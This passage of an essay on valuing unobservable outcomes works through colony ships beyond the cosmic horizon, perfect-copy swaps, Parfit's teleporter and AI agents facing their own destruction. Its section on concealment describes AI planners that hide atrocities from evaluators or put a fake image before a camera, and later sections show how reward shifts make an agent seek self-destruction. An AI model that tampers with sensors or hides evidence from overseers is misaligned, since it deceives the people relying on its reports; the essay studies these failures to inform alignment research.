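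Buying the real ship raises the probability of the colony from 0 to 0.1, so the constant-shift proof does not apply, even though the colony is beyond observation. The proof does apply to an equally unobservable civilisation that already exists 30 billion light years away, because nothing the sender does now can reach it, at least if the civilisation's choices are not correlated with the sender's.

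A designer who wanted to express utility in predictive states could still count the colony's value by assigning it before the ship crosses the horizon. On the launch pad, the real ship and the decoy are in different predictive states because an inspection would tell them apart. The sender could also travel with the ship and see whether a colony results, so the expected value of 100 at launch is the expected score of a possible experiment, as Kosoy's theorem requires. Once the ship has crossed, a sender who stayed home can no longer run such an experiment, so a designer who assigned the value only then would give the real ship and the decoy the same score.

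Defining utility on later observations also makes the colonists' importance depend on the physics of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Davis (2025) explains in *The Expanding Universe* that an event horizon exists only if the expansion accelerates. Ord's figures assume that dark energy keeps a constant density. According to *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025), measurements by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument favour a dark energy that changes over time, at a level of 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations depending on the data included. This does not show that the acceleration will end. If it did end and the universe kept expanding, a message from the colony would eventually reach home.

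Suppose a sender who cares only about observations would value such a message at 1,000. If r is the probability that the acceleration ends in time, the real ship is worth 0.1 × r × 1,000 − 5 to this sender, which beats the decoy when r is above 1%. Whether the colonists are worth even one unit to this sender therefore depends on cosmology. A sender who values the colonists themselves can ignore whether the acceleration will end, since the colonists would be just as happy whether or not their message got through.

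### Implied and additional invisibles

The calculation assumes that the ship continues to exist after it crosses the horizon. Yudkowsky defended this assumption with the simpler example of a photon, a particle of light, sent into the empty space between superclusters. At some point the sender can no longer interact with it, even in principle. He argued that it would be silly to think the photon disappears then, because that would violate the conservation of energy and most other physical laws.

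The appeal to conservation needs a qualification because, according to Davis, an expanding universe has no conserved total energy. As a region grows with the expansion, the radiation in it loses energy because the expansion stretches its wavelength. But general relativity does conserve energy at every point and in every interaction. A photon that vanished would violate this local law, so Yudkowsky's argument still holds.

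More generally, he argued that nobody needs to assign a separate probability to this particular photon's survival, because experiments support general laws that imply it. He called belief in the surviving photon a belief in the implied invisible. Somebody who thinks that the Flying Spaghetti Monster ate the photon, or who thinks for no reason that it hit a speck of dust, believes in an additional invisible, which the tested laws do not imply.

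Yudkowsky connected the distinction to Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the observations, and gives shorter programs higher probability. The memory needed to run a program doesn't affect its probability. Adding a billion galaxies that obey the same laws therefore takes no extra code, but deleting whatever crosses somebody's horizon takes an extra rule. That rule would also have to specify whose horizon matters, because every galaxy has its own. One commenter asked whether the ship's passengers should worry that Earth would vanish during the journey.

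If q is the probability that the ship vanishes on crossing, the real ship is worth 100 × (1 − q) − 5, which beats the decoy unless q is above 99%. Suppose the deletion rule takes only ten extra bits of code. Each bit halves the probability, so the rule starts with odds of 1 to 1,024 against the ordinary laws. No later observation can change those odds, since both hypotheses predict the same observations. This puts q far below 99%, so the sender should buy the real ship.

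Some commenters questioned the accounting. One thought that memory might deserve a small penalty, which would favour a universe that deletes things, though he expected this to make no difference to most judgements. Deletion would also be quite likely in some circumstances. For example, the designer of a low-compute simulated world, of the kind Rosas and colleagues study, might save computation by dropping any object that could no longer influence the observations. A program with good evidence that it lived in such a world should assign q a much higher value, and should buy the decoy if q exceeds 99%.

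### A filter for unobservable outcomes

Yudkowsky's distinction suggests a rule that a choice should give weight to unobservable outcomes only if they follow from well-tested laws. The rule has to be looser than his wording to cover the colony, because he wrote of logical implications and no law implies that this ship will succeed. Tested knowledge instead supports a probability of about 0.1, based on how often engines fail, how much damage dust does at high speed and how often settlements survive. Such knowledge can also count against an unobservable outcome. As a commenter noted, a photon with the wrong energy would very likely collide with background radiation and turn into an electron and a positron, so the tested laws would imply its destruction.

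With that adjustment, the rule handles the mouse in the sealed vault well. The belief that Left feeds the mouse deserves weight if it rests on the electrician's memory, and is an additional belief if it rests on nothing. The rule also covers another commenter's example, in which a machine tortures a person in a black box for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. Whoever built the machine knows what it does from ordinary engineering, and the commenter gave the torture a negative value even though nobody could ever observe it.

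Yudkowsky himself named an exception. In his example, undetectable demons are watching you, and if you ever say the word "Niblick", they will torture 3^^^3 people for a year in a place you can never check. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, more than seven trillion levels high. Nothing in tested physics implies that these demons exist, so under the rule you would ignore them.

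However, ignoring them is not the same as giving them probability zero. Yudkowsky's more careful version was that additional invisibles should keep their "unaltered prior probability", meaning the probability they had before any evidence. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the demons, which gives them a probability of around 1 in 10³⁰¹. Dividing 3^^^3 by 10³⁰¹ still gives a number far too large to write down, so an agent that multiplies probabilities by utilities would put not saying the word above all its other goals.

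Other demons might torture just as many people if you never say it, but with stakes of 3^^^3, the two possibilities cancel out only if the two kinds of demon are almost exactly equally likely. Nothing guarantees that they are. The same symmetry made Left and Right tie at p = 0.5, and it is just as easily broken here.

A limit on utility works better. If no outcome can be more than a billion units better or worse than another, the demons contribute at most 10⁹ / 10³⁰¹, a negligible amount, so the ship keeps its lead of 99. But this protection comes from a decision about values, not from the distinction between implied and additional invisibles. The same problem would arise, at the same tiny probability, if the demons promised to appear afterwards and show their victims, so it isn't specific to things nobody can observe.

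Yudkowsky could not think of a case where his principle fails in human practice. The colony example supports him that far, because the colony's value does not depend on a tiny probability. The sender could be wrong about the chance of success by a factor of 50 and still be right to buy the real ship. The distinction works well as advice about where to get probabilities, but an agent with unlimited utilities cannot safely use it to discard the remaining possibilities.

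### Beliefs that predict nothing

Several readers of the essay said there was nothing to dispute. One commenter wrote that if he believed the universe stopped at the edge of his past and future light cones, he would expect the same experiences as Yudkowsky, so he saw no point in arguing. On this view, a belief matters only if it changes what you expect to perceive.

That is correct about prediction, because whether the ship survives makes no difference to any forecast of what the sender will see. But people also use beliefs to choose, and a sender who is certain that the ship vanishes will buy the decoy. A different commenter proposed a test better suited to choices, the "preferred action principle". If a model of reality makes all actions equally good, he ignores it as useless, without calling it false. This is close to asking whether a distinction is decision-idle. The model in which the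 ship survives passes the test because it makes one action better than the other by 99.

A deeper objection was that existence is a relation between things. According to the commenter who made it, when the photon gets far enough away, it leaves the set of things that interact with Yudkowsky, which for Yudkowsky is no different from destruction. It does not lose a property called existence. The commenter added that whether it exists relative to anything else was "utterly irrelevant". This view avoids the deletion rule and the extra code it requires, since nothing has to happen to the photon at the horizon.

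Yudkowsky's follow-up, *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), proposes that a statement can be true or false if it concerns something you can find by tracing causal links forwards or backwards from yourself. The sender saw the shipyard, the shipyard produced the ship, and the ship went over the horizon. People have observed each kind of link many times. The claim that the ship continues to exist is therefore true, though untestable.

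The moment of choice is also a problem for the relational view. The colony will never affect the sender, but the sender is about to affect the colony, so a set that counts one-way interactions still includes the colony. To choose between the ship and the decoy, the sender has to consider what each would cause. Someone who holds the relational view can accept all this and reply that only things that will affect her matter to her, but that is a claim about value rather than existence.

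Another commenter argued that even ordinary prudence concerns somebody you can't interact with when you decide. You eat so that your future self will be well fed, just as you act on compassion so that a stranger will be happier. A sender who buys the decoy to save 1 unit is acting for a later self whose enjoyment her present self won't experience. The comparison weakens the idea that only observable results can motivate a choice, but it doesn't refute a sender who cares only about her own future, since she will remember choosing the decoy and will share no memories with the colonists.

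Yudkowsky asked about "purely altruistic effort", so he assumed a sender who cares about other people. For that sender, deleting the colony from the utility function leads to the wrong purchase. Neither expected utility theory nor the physics of the horizon requires anyone to care about others, and a sender who only wants to see a successful launch can get that from the decoy for less money. A sender who values the colonists and accepts the decoy as genuine loses 99 units of expected utility and will never see any evidence of the loss.

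## Destroying an original after making a perfect copy

The sender of the colony ship cannot observe whether there are colonists beyond the horizon, but that difference still exists somewhere. An action can also make a difference that lies entirely in the past by the time anyone could look for it. Suppose a woman owns a landscape that her grandmother painted, and a machine offers to replace it with an atom-for-atom copy. If she accepts, the machine burns the original, hangs the copy on the same nail and erases every record of the swap. It erases her memory of the offer either way, because if she remembered refusing, she would know that the original was still there.

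Nothing that she or anyone else perceives from then on will depend on whether the swap took place. But until the machine starts, she fully controls whether the painting burns, because it burns only if she says yes.

### An offer of one dollar

The machine's owner offers her a dollar to allow the swap. If her utility depends only on the later predictive state, she should accept, because the dollar is the only difference in what she can expect to see. If she values having the original at 500 dollars, she should refuse.

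The dollar must not act as a record of the swap. So suppose her bank sometimes credits a stray dollar to her account, and she could never trace where an extra dollar came from. There are now three possible histories, which she values as follows.

| What happens | What she can observe later | Her utility, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| No swap, no extra dollar | A painting | 500 |
| Swap, one dollar in payment | A painting and an extra dollar | 1 |
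| No swap, one stray dollar | A painting and an extra dollar | 501 |

No function of the later predictive state can match the last column. Any such function must give the swap and the stray dollar the same number, because they lead to the same forecast. If it ranks a stray dollar above no dollar, it must also rank the swap above no swap, so she accepts the swap. It could make her refuse only by ranking an extra dollar below none, and then she would refuse the stray dollar too.

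Her refusal is an ordinary choice. Raising the offer would show that she turns down 499 dollars and takes 501, the same way one would measure her attachment to a car. Her preference therefore has definite content, and it is not decision-idle, since removing it changes her answer. The constant-shift proof doesn't apply because accepting the offer raises the probability that the painting burns from 0 to 1.

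The offer also makes the preference visible in her behaviour. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* points out that behaviour cannot show how much people value things that their choices do not influence. If the only possible swap had happened or failed to happen last year, her feelings about it would not affect anything she did.

Because she forgets, she can't be sure that the painting on her wall is still the original if the machine's owner may have called before. Let q be the probability that it is. Allowing a swap then costs her an expected 500q dollars, so she should refuse a dollar only if q is above 0.002. She can be fairly sure that the original is still there if she knows she would refuse every offer, but knowing that she often accepts lowers q and therefore her expected loss from another swap.

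### Utility over states and over histories

A utility function over states depends only on how things are at one time. A utility function over histories depends on the whole course of events, so it can give different numbers to two histories that end in the same way. The woman has a utility function over histories. The utility function that averages out hidden variables can represent her choices, because it takes her actions as an input and can score "accept" below "refuse".

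The more finely a state is described, the more information about the past it contains. In the discussion of *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, a commenter imagined somebody with infinite computing power who wants exact probabilities for what a particular brontosaur ate 123 million years ago. That person would have to consider even a single photon, because traces of the past are scattered through everything. Likewise, a complete physical description of the world after the fire might show whether the painting burned, from the positions of the smoke particles. A utility function over complete physical states could then penalise the swap, but one over predictive states could not, because predictive states include only differences that might show up in an observation, and in this example none ever will.

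A designer could try adding up rewards over time instead of scoring only the final state. While the painting is burning, somebody could walk in and see it, so that moment belongs to a different predictive state from one in which nothing is burning. A running total could therefore subtract 500 during the fire, much as the designer in the colony example could assign the colony's value before the ship crossed the horizon. Such a total is already a utility function over histories, but a limited one, because it misses anything that nobody could have witnessed even at the time, such as a swap inside a chamber that cannot be opened until the machine has finished.

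### What the copy of a painting lacks

For someone who values a painting only for how it looks, the copy has everything that matters. It has the same colours and the same cracks in the varnish, and it will give the same pleasure, so she should take the dollar.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains what the copy does lack. Two white billiard balls may be qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, without being numerically identical, or one and the same ball. For a ball on the table today to be the ball that somebody played with last year, three things must be true on the standard view:

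- a line through space and time connects last year's ball to today's
- there was a billiard ball at every point on the line
- the ball's existence at each point was partly caused by its existence at the point just before

The machine burns the canvas her grandmother painted. If the woman values the landscape because her grandmother worked on that very canvas, the swap takes away something she values. The copy lacks that history, and the history is as ordinary a fact as her grandmother's ability to paint. She could refuse the dollar even if she knew everything about the copy.

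She does have to say which kind of history she cares about, because the copy's brushstrokes also go back to her grandmother, by way of a scan. Parfit observes that what counts as continuity varies from one kind of thing to another. A caterpillar and a butterfly are stages of one organism, but an artist who turns a self-portrait into a portrait of his father has destroyed the self-portrait, even though the two pictures are more alike than a caterpillar and a butterfly are. A wooden ship is still the same ship after fifty years of repairs have replaced every plank. The woman might accept a restorer who renewed the paint grain by grain over fifty years, and somebody else might not. They disagree about value, and each person's preference would affect what they did.

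A preference based on bare identity is harder to defend. Suppose two new billiard balls came from the same mould and have always sat side by side in a box. Only one is needed, and somebody offers their owner a dollar for permission to destroy the left one and put the right one in its place. The balls look the same and have the same kind of history, so the only difference is which ball she keeps. She could turn down this dollar too, and her refusal would be just as real a choice, but it is difficult to say what she would be protecting. The dollar test can show that a preference affects choices, but not that there is a good reason for it.

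### Parfit's teleporter

Refusing seems much more reasonable when the original is a person. In Parfit's story, a traveller enters a Teletransporter on Earth and presses a button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record takes three minutes to reach Mars by radio, and a second machine there builds a Replica out of new matter. The person who wakes up remembers pressing the button and has the cut on his upper lip from that morning's shave. Some readers think the traveller has taken a fast trip, while others think he has died and somebody exactly like him has begun to live.

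To turn this into the copying case, suppose that the machines copy and destroy the traveller one night in his bedroom, and that he will not remember agreeing to it. He gets a dollar. If the destruction is instant and painless, the Replica will have every experience that the traveller would have had. The only differences left are the break in his brain's history and, if there is such a thing, the loss of his bare identity.

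Parfit also describes a version in which the original goes on having experiences. In the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within a few days. He talks to his Replica on Mars, who promises to look after his children and finish his book. Parfit (1987) later adds that the traveller's friends and relatives may not even know that the Replica is not him. But the Replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. Somebody lives through those last days and the heart attack, and that remains true even if a machine later erases all trace of them. An agent who cares about suffering therefore has a reason to refuse a dollar for this version, whatever it thinks about identity.

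Parfit holds that "being destroyed and Replicated is about as good as ordinary survival." He thinks what matters is a relation of memory, intention and character between a person now and a person later. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, summarises this "Relation R" as psychological connectedness and continuity with any cause. A Replica has this relation to the original.

In one of his arguments, Parfit imagines a range of operations in which surgeons replace between 1% and 100% of a person's cells with exact duplicates. If the patient survives the first operation and dies in the last, and if survival is always yes or no, there must be a critical percentage at which the patient stops surviving. No experiment could find it, because every patient would wake up convinced that he had survived. Parfit finds it hard to believe that a few extra cells could make the difference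 between life and death. He concludes that in the middle of the range the question "Will that be me?" is empty. The answers "yes" and "no" would describe the same course of events, and someone who knew which cells the surgeons would replace would already know everything.

The book's argument from division, reprinted in Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, removes the worry about new matter. Surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into the body of one of his two identical brothers. If only one half survives, the man survives as the person with that half. If both survive, there are two people, and Parfit thinks it best to say that neither is the original man. Yet each has everything that would count as survival if the other did not exist. "Nothing is missing", Parfit writes, so the man should not regard division as being like death, even though nobody afterwards will be him.

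Parfit gives a more general argument in *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995). If personal identity just consists in other facts, such as facts about brains and memories, then only those other facts can matter. Mark Johnston replied that the lower-level facts may matter because of the higher-level facts they make up. For example, it might be worth keeping an unconscious patient's heart beating because this keeps the patient alive. He added that Parfit's reasoning would make everything worthless if all facts consist in facts about particles. Parfit answered that he meant a closer relation. Anyone who knows all about the physical and psychological continuities and understands the word "person" can work out the facts about identity, but nobody could work out the facts about a person from particle movements and a knowledge of language. He argued that anyone who still cares about identity once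 all the other facts are known is treating language as more important than reality.

This is a strong argument against refusing the dollar for the sake of bare identity. A believer in souls could resist it by saying that each person is a separate mental thing, a Cartesian Ego, which the Replica would lack. Parfit considers a version of this belief in which one Ego might replace another at any moment and inherit all its memories. There would be no evidence of the change, "public or private", so one could not even say that it was unlikely. The believer then has no reason to refuse, because for all he knows, his Ego is as likely to vanish if he stays in bed as if he accepts the swap. He is in the same position as Kosoy's agent at p = 0.5. Evidence that Egos depend on particular brains would give him a reason to refuse, but Parfit thinks that no such evidence exists.

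Neither argument removes the difference in history. A brain continuing to exist and a machine destroying it and building another are different events, not different descriptions of the same event. Parfit thinks this difference matters little, but someone can disagree with him without being confused about any fact. In another of his examples, a partly paralysed man can have his head grafted onto the healthy body of his dying twin. Parfit himself says it would perhaps not be irrational to regret slightly the loss of the old body, though a cure for paralysis would heavily outweigh the regret. A gain of one dollar might not outweigh it.

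### The person in the sealed box

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined 50 years of untraceable torture in a black box and called his aversion to it one of the stronger drives built into him.

Adding a copy makes the box resemble the other cases. Before the torture starts, the machine scans the victim. After 50 years it destroys the victim and releases a Replica built from the scan, who remembers nothing of the box. A second machine keeps its occupant unconscious for 50 years and then does the same. The Replicas are exactly alike, and so is everything that anyone could observe after the boxes open. An agent whose utility depends only on the later predictive state would accept a dollar to use the first machine instead of the second.

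Both boxes destroy an original and release a copy, so identity and bodily continuity are the same in each. The only difference is 50 years of pain. The quality of the copy doesn't affect whether those years were bad for the person who lived through them, so the reply that the copy has everything that matters fails here.

Parfit's charge of emptiness also fails by his own account. He imagines scientists who know all about the behaviour and nervous system of a strange creature, perhaps an insect or an extraterrestrial, that wriggles as if injured. They ask whether it is in great pain or merely like a machine without feeling. Parfit finds it "incredible" to suggest, as a behaviourist might, that these are two descriptions of one state of affairs. Pain and its absence are different possibilities, even if no test can distinguish them. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument about personal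 identity and still reject the dollar for the box.

The torture is over when the box opens, so this loss also lies in the past, and only a utility function over histories can count it afterward. But the torture was bad whether or not one attaches special value to the past, because it was happening to somebody at the time and the operator could have prevented it.

A utility function that adds up rewards over time works better here than one that scores only the final state, provided that somebody could open the box during the 50 years and look. Each moment of the torture then differs from an ordinary moment in what an observer could see. If the box cannot be opened until the evidence is gone, the total is the same with or without the torture, so whether the pain counts would depend on how securely the box is locked.

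Another commenter wrote that one should believe in a departed photon because one remembers sending it, and should stop believing if the memory is erased. That may be good advice about belief. An operator who took the dollar and forgot about it would have no reason to suspect what she had done, and she might be happy. But the advice can't help her decide whether to take the dollar, because at that point she still knows exactly what the machine will do.

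### Systems that gain by concealment

In the examples so far, an outsider offers to hide the evidence. An AI system may also come to hide evidence on its own if its designers score it on evidence that arrives later. *The Pointers Problem* describes a system that tries to learn what a person wants from how he ranks pictures of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly happening in an obscure country. He would hate that world, but he doesn't notice the genocide in the pictures, so he doesn't rank it any lower. The mass graves he does see are usually in pictures of news broadcasts, and he ranks those worlds low. The system may conclude that he wants mass killings kept out of the news.

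Suppose preventing the killings lowers utility by 5, keeping reporters away lowers it by 1, and the killings themselves lower it by 1,000. If the pictures look equally peaceful in both cases, the system scores prevention at −5 and keeping reporters away at −1. It therefore keeps reporters away, and the actual utility is −1,001.

These killings are unseen but still observable, because a traveller could find the graves. A utility function over predictive states would therefore count them at first. But if it scored only the final state, it would reward completing the cover-up. Once somebody had removed the graves, the witnesses and the records, the forecast would be the same as if nobody had died, and the score would recover.

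Wentworth considers having the system describe its possible actions and asking people to rank those instead. People would then judge before the act, while the difference can still be detected, but they may be unable to foresee all of an action's effects or may have mistaken beliefs about the world. They may also lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a premodern thinker would have lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering.

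He also raises the opposite difficulty, that people may value things that do not exist. If somebody wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful system should do. Concern for a Cartesian Ego may be a preference of this sort, but concern for people in a distant country is not. A designer who deleted both concerns because neither affects the pictures would be ignoring this difference.

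*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem. Designers train a model to predict what cameras will show, then search for actions whose predicted pictures look good. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras. If an action will cover a camera, the model needs that information to predict the picture, but the picture doesn't reveal it. The problem is how to get the model to report such facts.

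*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* summarises an example in which a diamond is kept in a vault. A predictor takes in the video feed and a plan for the vault's defences, and a planner searches for plans that end with a diamond still on the video. One such plan puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. If that is easier than stopping a thief, a planner scored on the video may choose it. The owner then has no diamond, which is a loss even to someone who doesn't care about an object's history.

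The owner could ask the predictor what has happened to the diamond, but the answer is useful only if it is honest. Friedl et al. (2026) have since formalized this problem using causal influence diagrams. They describe it as training a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about variables hidden from the person asking.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking at how the prediction comes about. Normally, the predictor predicts that a diamond will be visible because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays put. If it predicts the same after a robbery because the robber has left a good fake, the usual explanation no longer applies, and the method could raise a warning. One suggested test uses the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules. Two sensors 50 rows and 50 columns apart fire exactly 200 steps apart. Normally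 this happens because one moving pattern, a glider, travels from the first sensor to the second, but two separate gliders could produce the same readings by coincidence. A successful method would tell these cases apart. The approach depends on a definition of "explanation", and ARC acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate one.

ARC even considers a robber who leaves a perfect replica, "down to the position of each atom". Normally the arrangement persists because the forces between the atoms hold it steady against small disturbances. In the robbery, it persists because somebody engineered an enormous disturbance to leave the same arrangement behind. The proposed method would raise the alarm for the replica as well as for the screen. An owner who only wants a diamond could ignore the alarm for the replica, but one whose grandmother wore the stone would want to know about the swap.

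## Outcomes that follow the agent's own destruction

Some actions destroy the agent, so it can't perceive what happens afterwards. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot whose main goal is to keep one person alive. Assassins shoot at that person, and the robot can stop the bullets only by blocking them with its own body, which will destroy it. Blocking them may still be the best thing it can do, for example because it gives the person a chance to escape.

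Suppose the person survives with probability 0.8 if the robot blocks the bullets and 0.1 if it steps aside. The person's life is worth 100 and the robot's own survival is worth 10. Blocking is then worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 and stepping aside is worth 0.1 × 100 + 10 = 20, so the robot should block.

Kosoy's framework assumes that an agent acts and observes forever, so it must be adapted to describe the agent's death. The simplest way to do this is to add a special observation, a blank, which the robot never receives before its destruction and always receives afterwards. Once the robot is destroyed, the forecast is an endless series of blanks, whatever happens to the person. All outcomes in which the robot is destroyed therefore belong to one instrumental state, and the reward function must give them all the same number, d.

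A third option for the robot is to jump out of a window. This would destroy the robot and leave the person no safer than if it had stepped aside.

| | Chance that the person survives | Does the robot survive? | Real expected value | Score with one fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the bullets | 0.8 | No | 80 | d |
| Jump out of the window | 0.1 | No | 10 | d |
| Step aside | 0.1 | Yes | 20 | 20 |

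No value of d makes the robot prefer blocking to jumping. If d is below 20, the robot steps aside and gives up 60 units of real value. If d is above 20, blocking and jumping rank equally, above stepping aside, and a robot that tosses a coin between them achieves 45 on average. If d is above 110, the robot will jump out of the window even when nobody is shooting.

In the colony example, a designer could assign the colony's value at launch because the sender could have travelled with the ship and looked. The robot cannot observe the result of its own sacrifice, because any test of it ends the robot's observations too soon, although a bystander would see at once whether the person was alive.

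### A ghost that keeps watching

Kosoy also considers treating the destroyed agent as a "ghost", which still observes the real world but can no longer affect it. The bodyguard's ghost would see whether the person got away, so different outcomes could have different rewards, and blocking would again score 80.

An agent might arrive at this idea by itself. If its only input is a camera in a room, a simple hypothesis may describe that input as a video of the room that continues after somebody switches the agent off. But other hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen equally well and predict something different afterwards. Let g be the probability that the robot gives to a faithful video, and suppose that it otherwise expects blanks worth 0. Blocking then scores 80g, which beats stepping aside only if g is above 0.25. The robot cannot test which hypothesis is right, because they differ only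 in what they predict after its destruction.

Kosoy calls the ghost "a very fragile construct". A later essay by Kosoy and Appel, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, helps explain why. For an agent that models only its own inputs, "every pixel has gone black" is a very simple event, so a hypothesis needs little code to add a special rule for what happens after it. One such rule might be that the person always survives once the camera goes dark, and a robot that believed this would see nothing wrong with the window.

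Kosoy and Appel's own framework removes the sharp boundary between agent and environment. Its hypotheses describe the whole universe and the computations it runs, and the agent's preferences can depend on states it never observes. However, those preferences must satisfy a "monotonicity principle", roughly, that a universe running more computations is never worse. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must then treat death as the worst possible outcome. The bodyguard could still sacrifice itself, since it cares about somebody else, but it could never judge any world worse than an empty one.

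People do seem to make that judgement. Kosoy and Appel suggest several explanations. One is that something may be wrong with the formalism. Another is that nobody can be certain what follows death, so an agent will give some probability to an afterlife and may prefer death to the worst fate it can imagine. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) offers new definitions that drop the requirement.

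### Unobservable rewards and traps

A more direct repair is to allow many dead states, each with its own reward, that all produce only blanks. The person is alive in some of these states and dead in others. Blocking then scores 80 and jumping scores 10, as they should. However, Kosoy can no longer prove that an agent will learn to do well, because the agent cannot observe these rewards, just as it cannot observe the good and bad states in the example with Left and Right.

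Death also adds a difficulty that the agent choosing between Left and Right did not face, since it could switch actions at any time. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if reaching it causes a loss that keeps growing with time. In her example, an agent earns 1 per round as long as it chooses action a, but once it chooses b, it earns 0 from then on. In a second environment, a and b are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has to guess, and its first action may trap it.

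Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that no mistake is fatal, or by resetting the environment after each episode. Algorithms designed for repeated episodes may explore at random, and Kosoy notes that they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Entering traps may be acceptable in a simulation, but it is not acceptable when an algorithm is performing surgery.

Kosoy thinks that requiring only that the robot choose the best policy according to its current beliefs is too weak, because it guarantees nothing about any particular environment. If the robot believes that blocking works 80% of the time but its armour is useless, it will die without achieving anything or learning that it was wrong. Kosoy also thinks the requirement is too strong, because finding the best policy can take an impractical amount of computation.

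Even without the guarantee, evidence can support the 0.8. Engineers can fire at a spare body, and the robot can watch what happens when another robot blocks a bullet. It then has to assume that its own destruction would have similar effects, just as the sender of the colony ship assumes that physics stays the same beyond the horizon. For a decision that has to be made today, a well-supported estimate is more useful than a reward function that can be learned but scores the window and the bullets equally.

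### An adviser who knows about the traps

Finally, Kosoy tries to recover some of the lost guarantee by adding an adviser. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act for itself or let the adviser choose an action. The agent sees which action the adviser took and what happened next.

The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. It doesn't have to be good at the task. If a problem contains no traps, someone who acts at random meets both conditions, so an agent that always delegated might do badly.

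The algorithm works in stages:

1. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. A hypothesis covers both the environment and the adviser's behaviour.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, it follows the best policy for that hypothesis.
3. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still in play. If not, it delegates.
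4. It updates its beliefs after each round and discards any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

Kosoy proved that total regret grows more slowly than the time over which the agent plans. If that time becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret becomes 1,000 times larger and the typical number of delegations grows about tenfold. The proof covers problems with finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

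The bodyguard robot would use the adviser's choices in place of rewards it can't observe. An adviser who blocks bullets but never jumps out of windows shows the robot that the first kind of destruction is acceptable. In the 2019 essay, Kosoy sketched how to combine the two frameworks. Dead states could have any rewards, but rewards during the agent's life would still have to be testable by a method known to be safe. She thought a learning guarantee was plausible under these conditions but left the proof for future work.

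The robot would judge sacrifice only as well as its adviser does, so if the adviser overestimates the armour, the robot will too. This dependence could also make an agent easier to switch off, because Kosoy expects the agent to help with its own shutdown if the adviser would choose shutdown and that choice fits an admissible reward function.

### The reward hidden in missing probability

A fixed reward for death can enter a utility function without anyone choosing it. AIXI predicts its next percept by combining forecasts from a huge collection of programs. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no general method can find and remove them all. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1.

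Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing amount as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die at that step:

L = 1 − Σ P(e | history, action)

The sum runs over all possible percepts e. If these are light and darkness, and AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the remaining 0.1 is its probability of death, meaning that no further percept arrives. The agent also stops acting, because it needs a new percept before it can choose another action.

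"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" compares two definitions of death. In the first, the probabilities of the agent's possible next percepts add up to less than 1, and the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies. In the second, a dead agent enters a state it can never leave and receives the same percept forever. The paper proves that the two definitions give every policy the same value if the reward in the death state is 0. An agent with missing probabilities therefore behaves as though death were worth 0, even though nothing in its design specifies that value.

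If death is assigned a value of 0, whether it is good or bad for the agent depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues considered an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

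They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, by giving an AI system negative rewards so that it destroys itself once it becomes capable enough. They acknowledge that such a system would itself be dangerous and would need a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

### Why the constant-shift proof still holds

Shifting the rewards can make an agent seek death, even though the constant-shift proof establishes that adding the same amount to every outcome cannot change a ranking. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) illustrates this with a small environment. In each round, a safe action earns 1. A perilous action earns 2, but the agent has a 50% chance of dying before it receives the reward. The first round counts for one half, the second for one quarter, and so on.

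An agent that always takes the safe action gets ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. An agent that always takes the perilous action has a 50% chance of receiving the first reward, a 25% chance of receiving the second, and so on. Its expected total is 2 × (½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ⅛ × ⅛ + …) = 2/3, so the safe policy is better.

Now subtract 1 from the reward in each round, first only while the agent is alive and then in the death state as well.

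| | Original value | 1 subtracted while alive | 1 subtracted in every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always perilous | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The ranking reverses in the middle column because the amount subtracted depends on how long the agent lives. The safe policy loses 1, but the perilous policy loses only one third because its agent is likely to die early. In the last column, both policies lose exactly 1, so the safe policy keeps its lead of one third. The proof applies only to this kind of shift. Treating death as missing probability gives it a fixed reward of 0, so a designer who changes the range of rewards changes how death compares with life.

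The bodyguard's preference can reverse in the same way. If d is 0, it prefers stepping aside, which is worth 20, to the window. If we subtract 30 from every score it can get while it survives, stepping aside falls to −10 and it prefers to jump.

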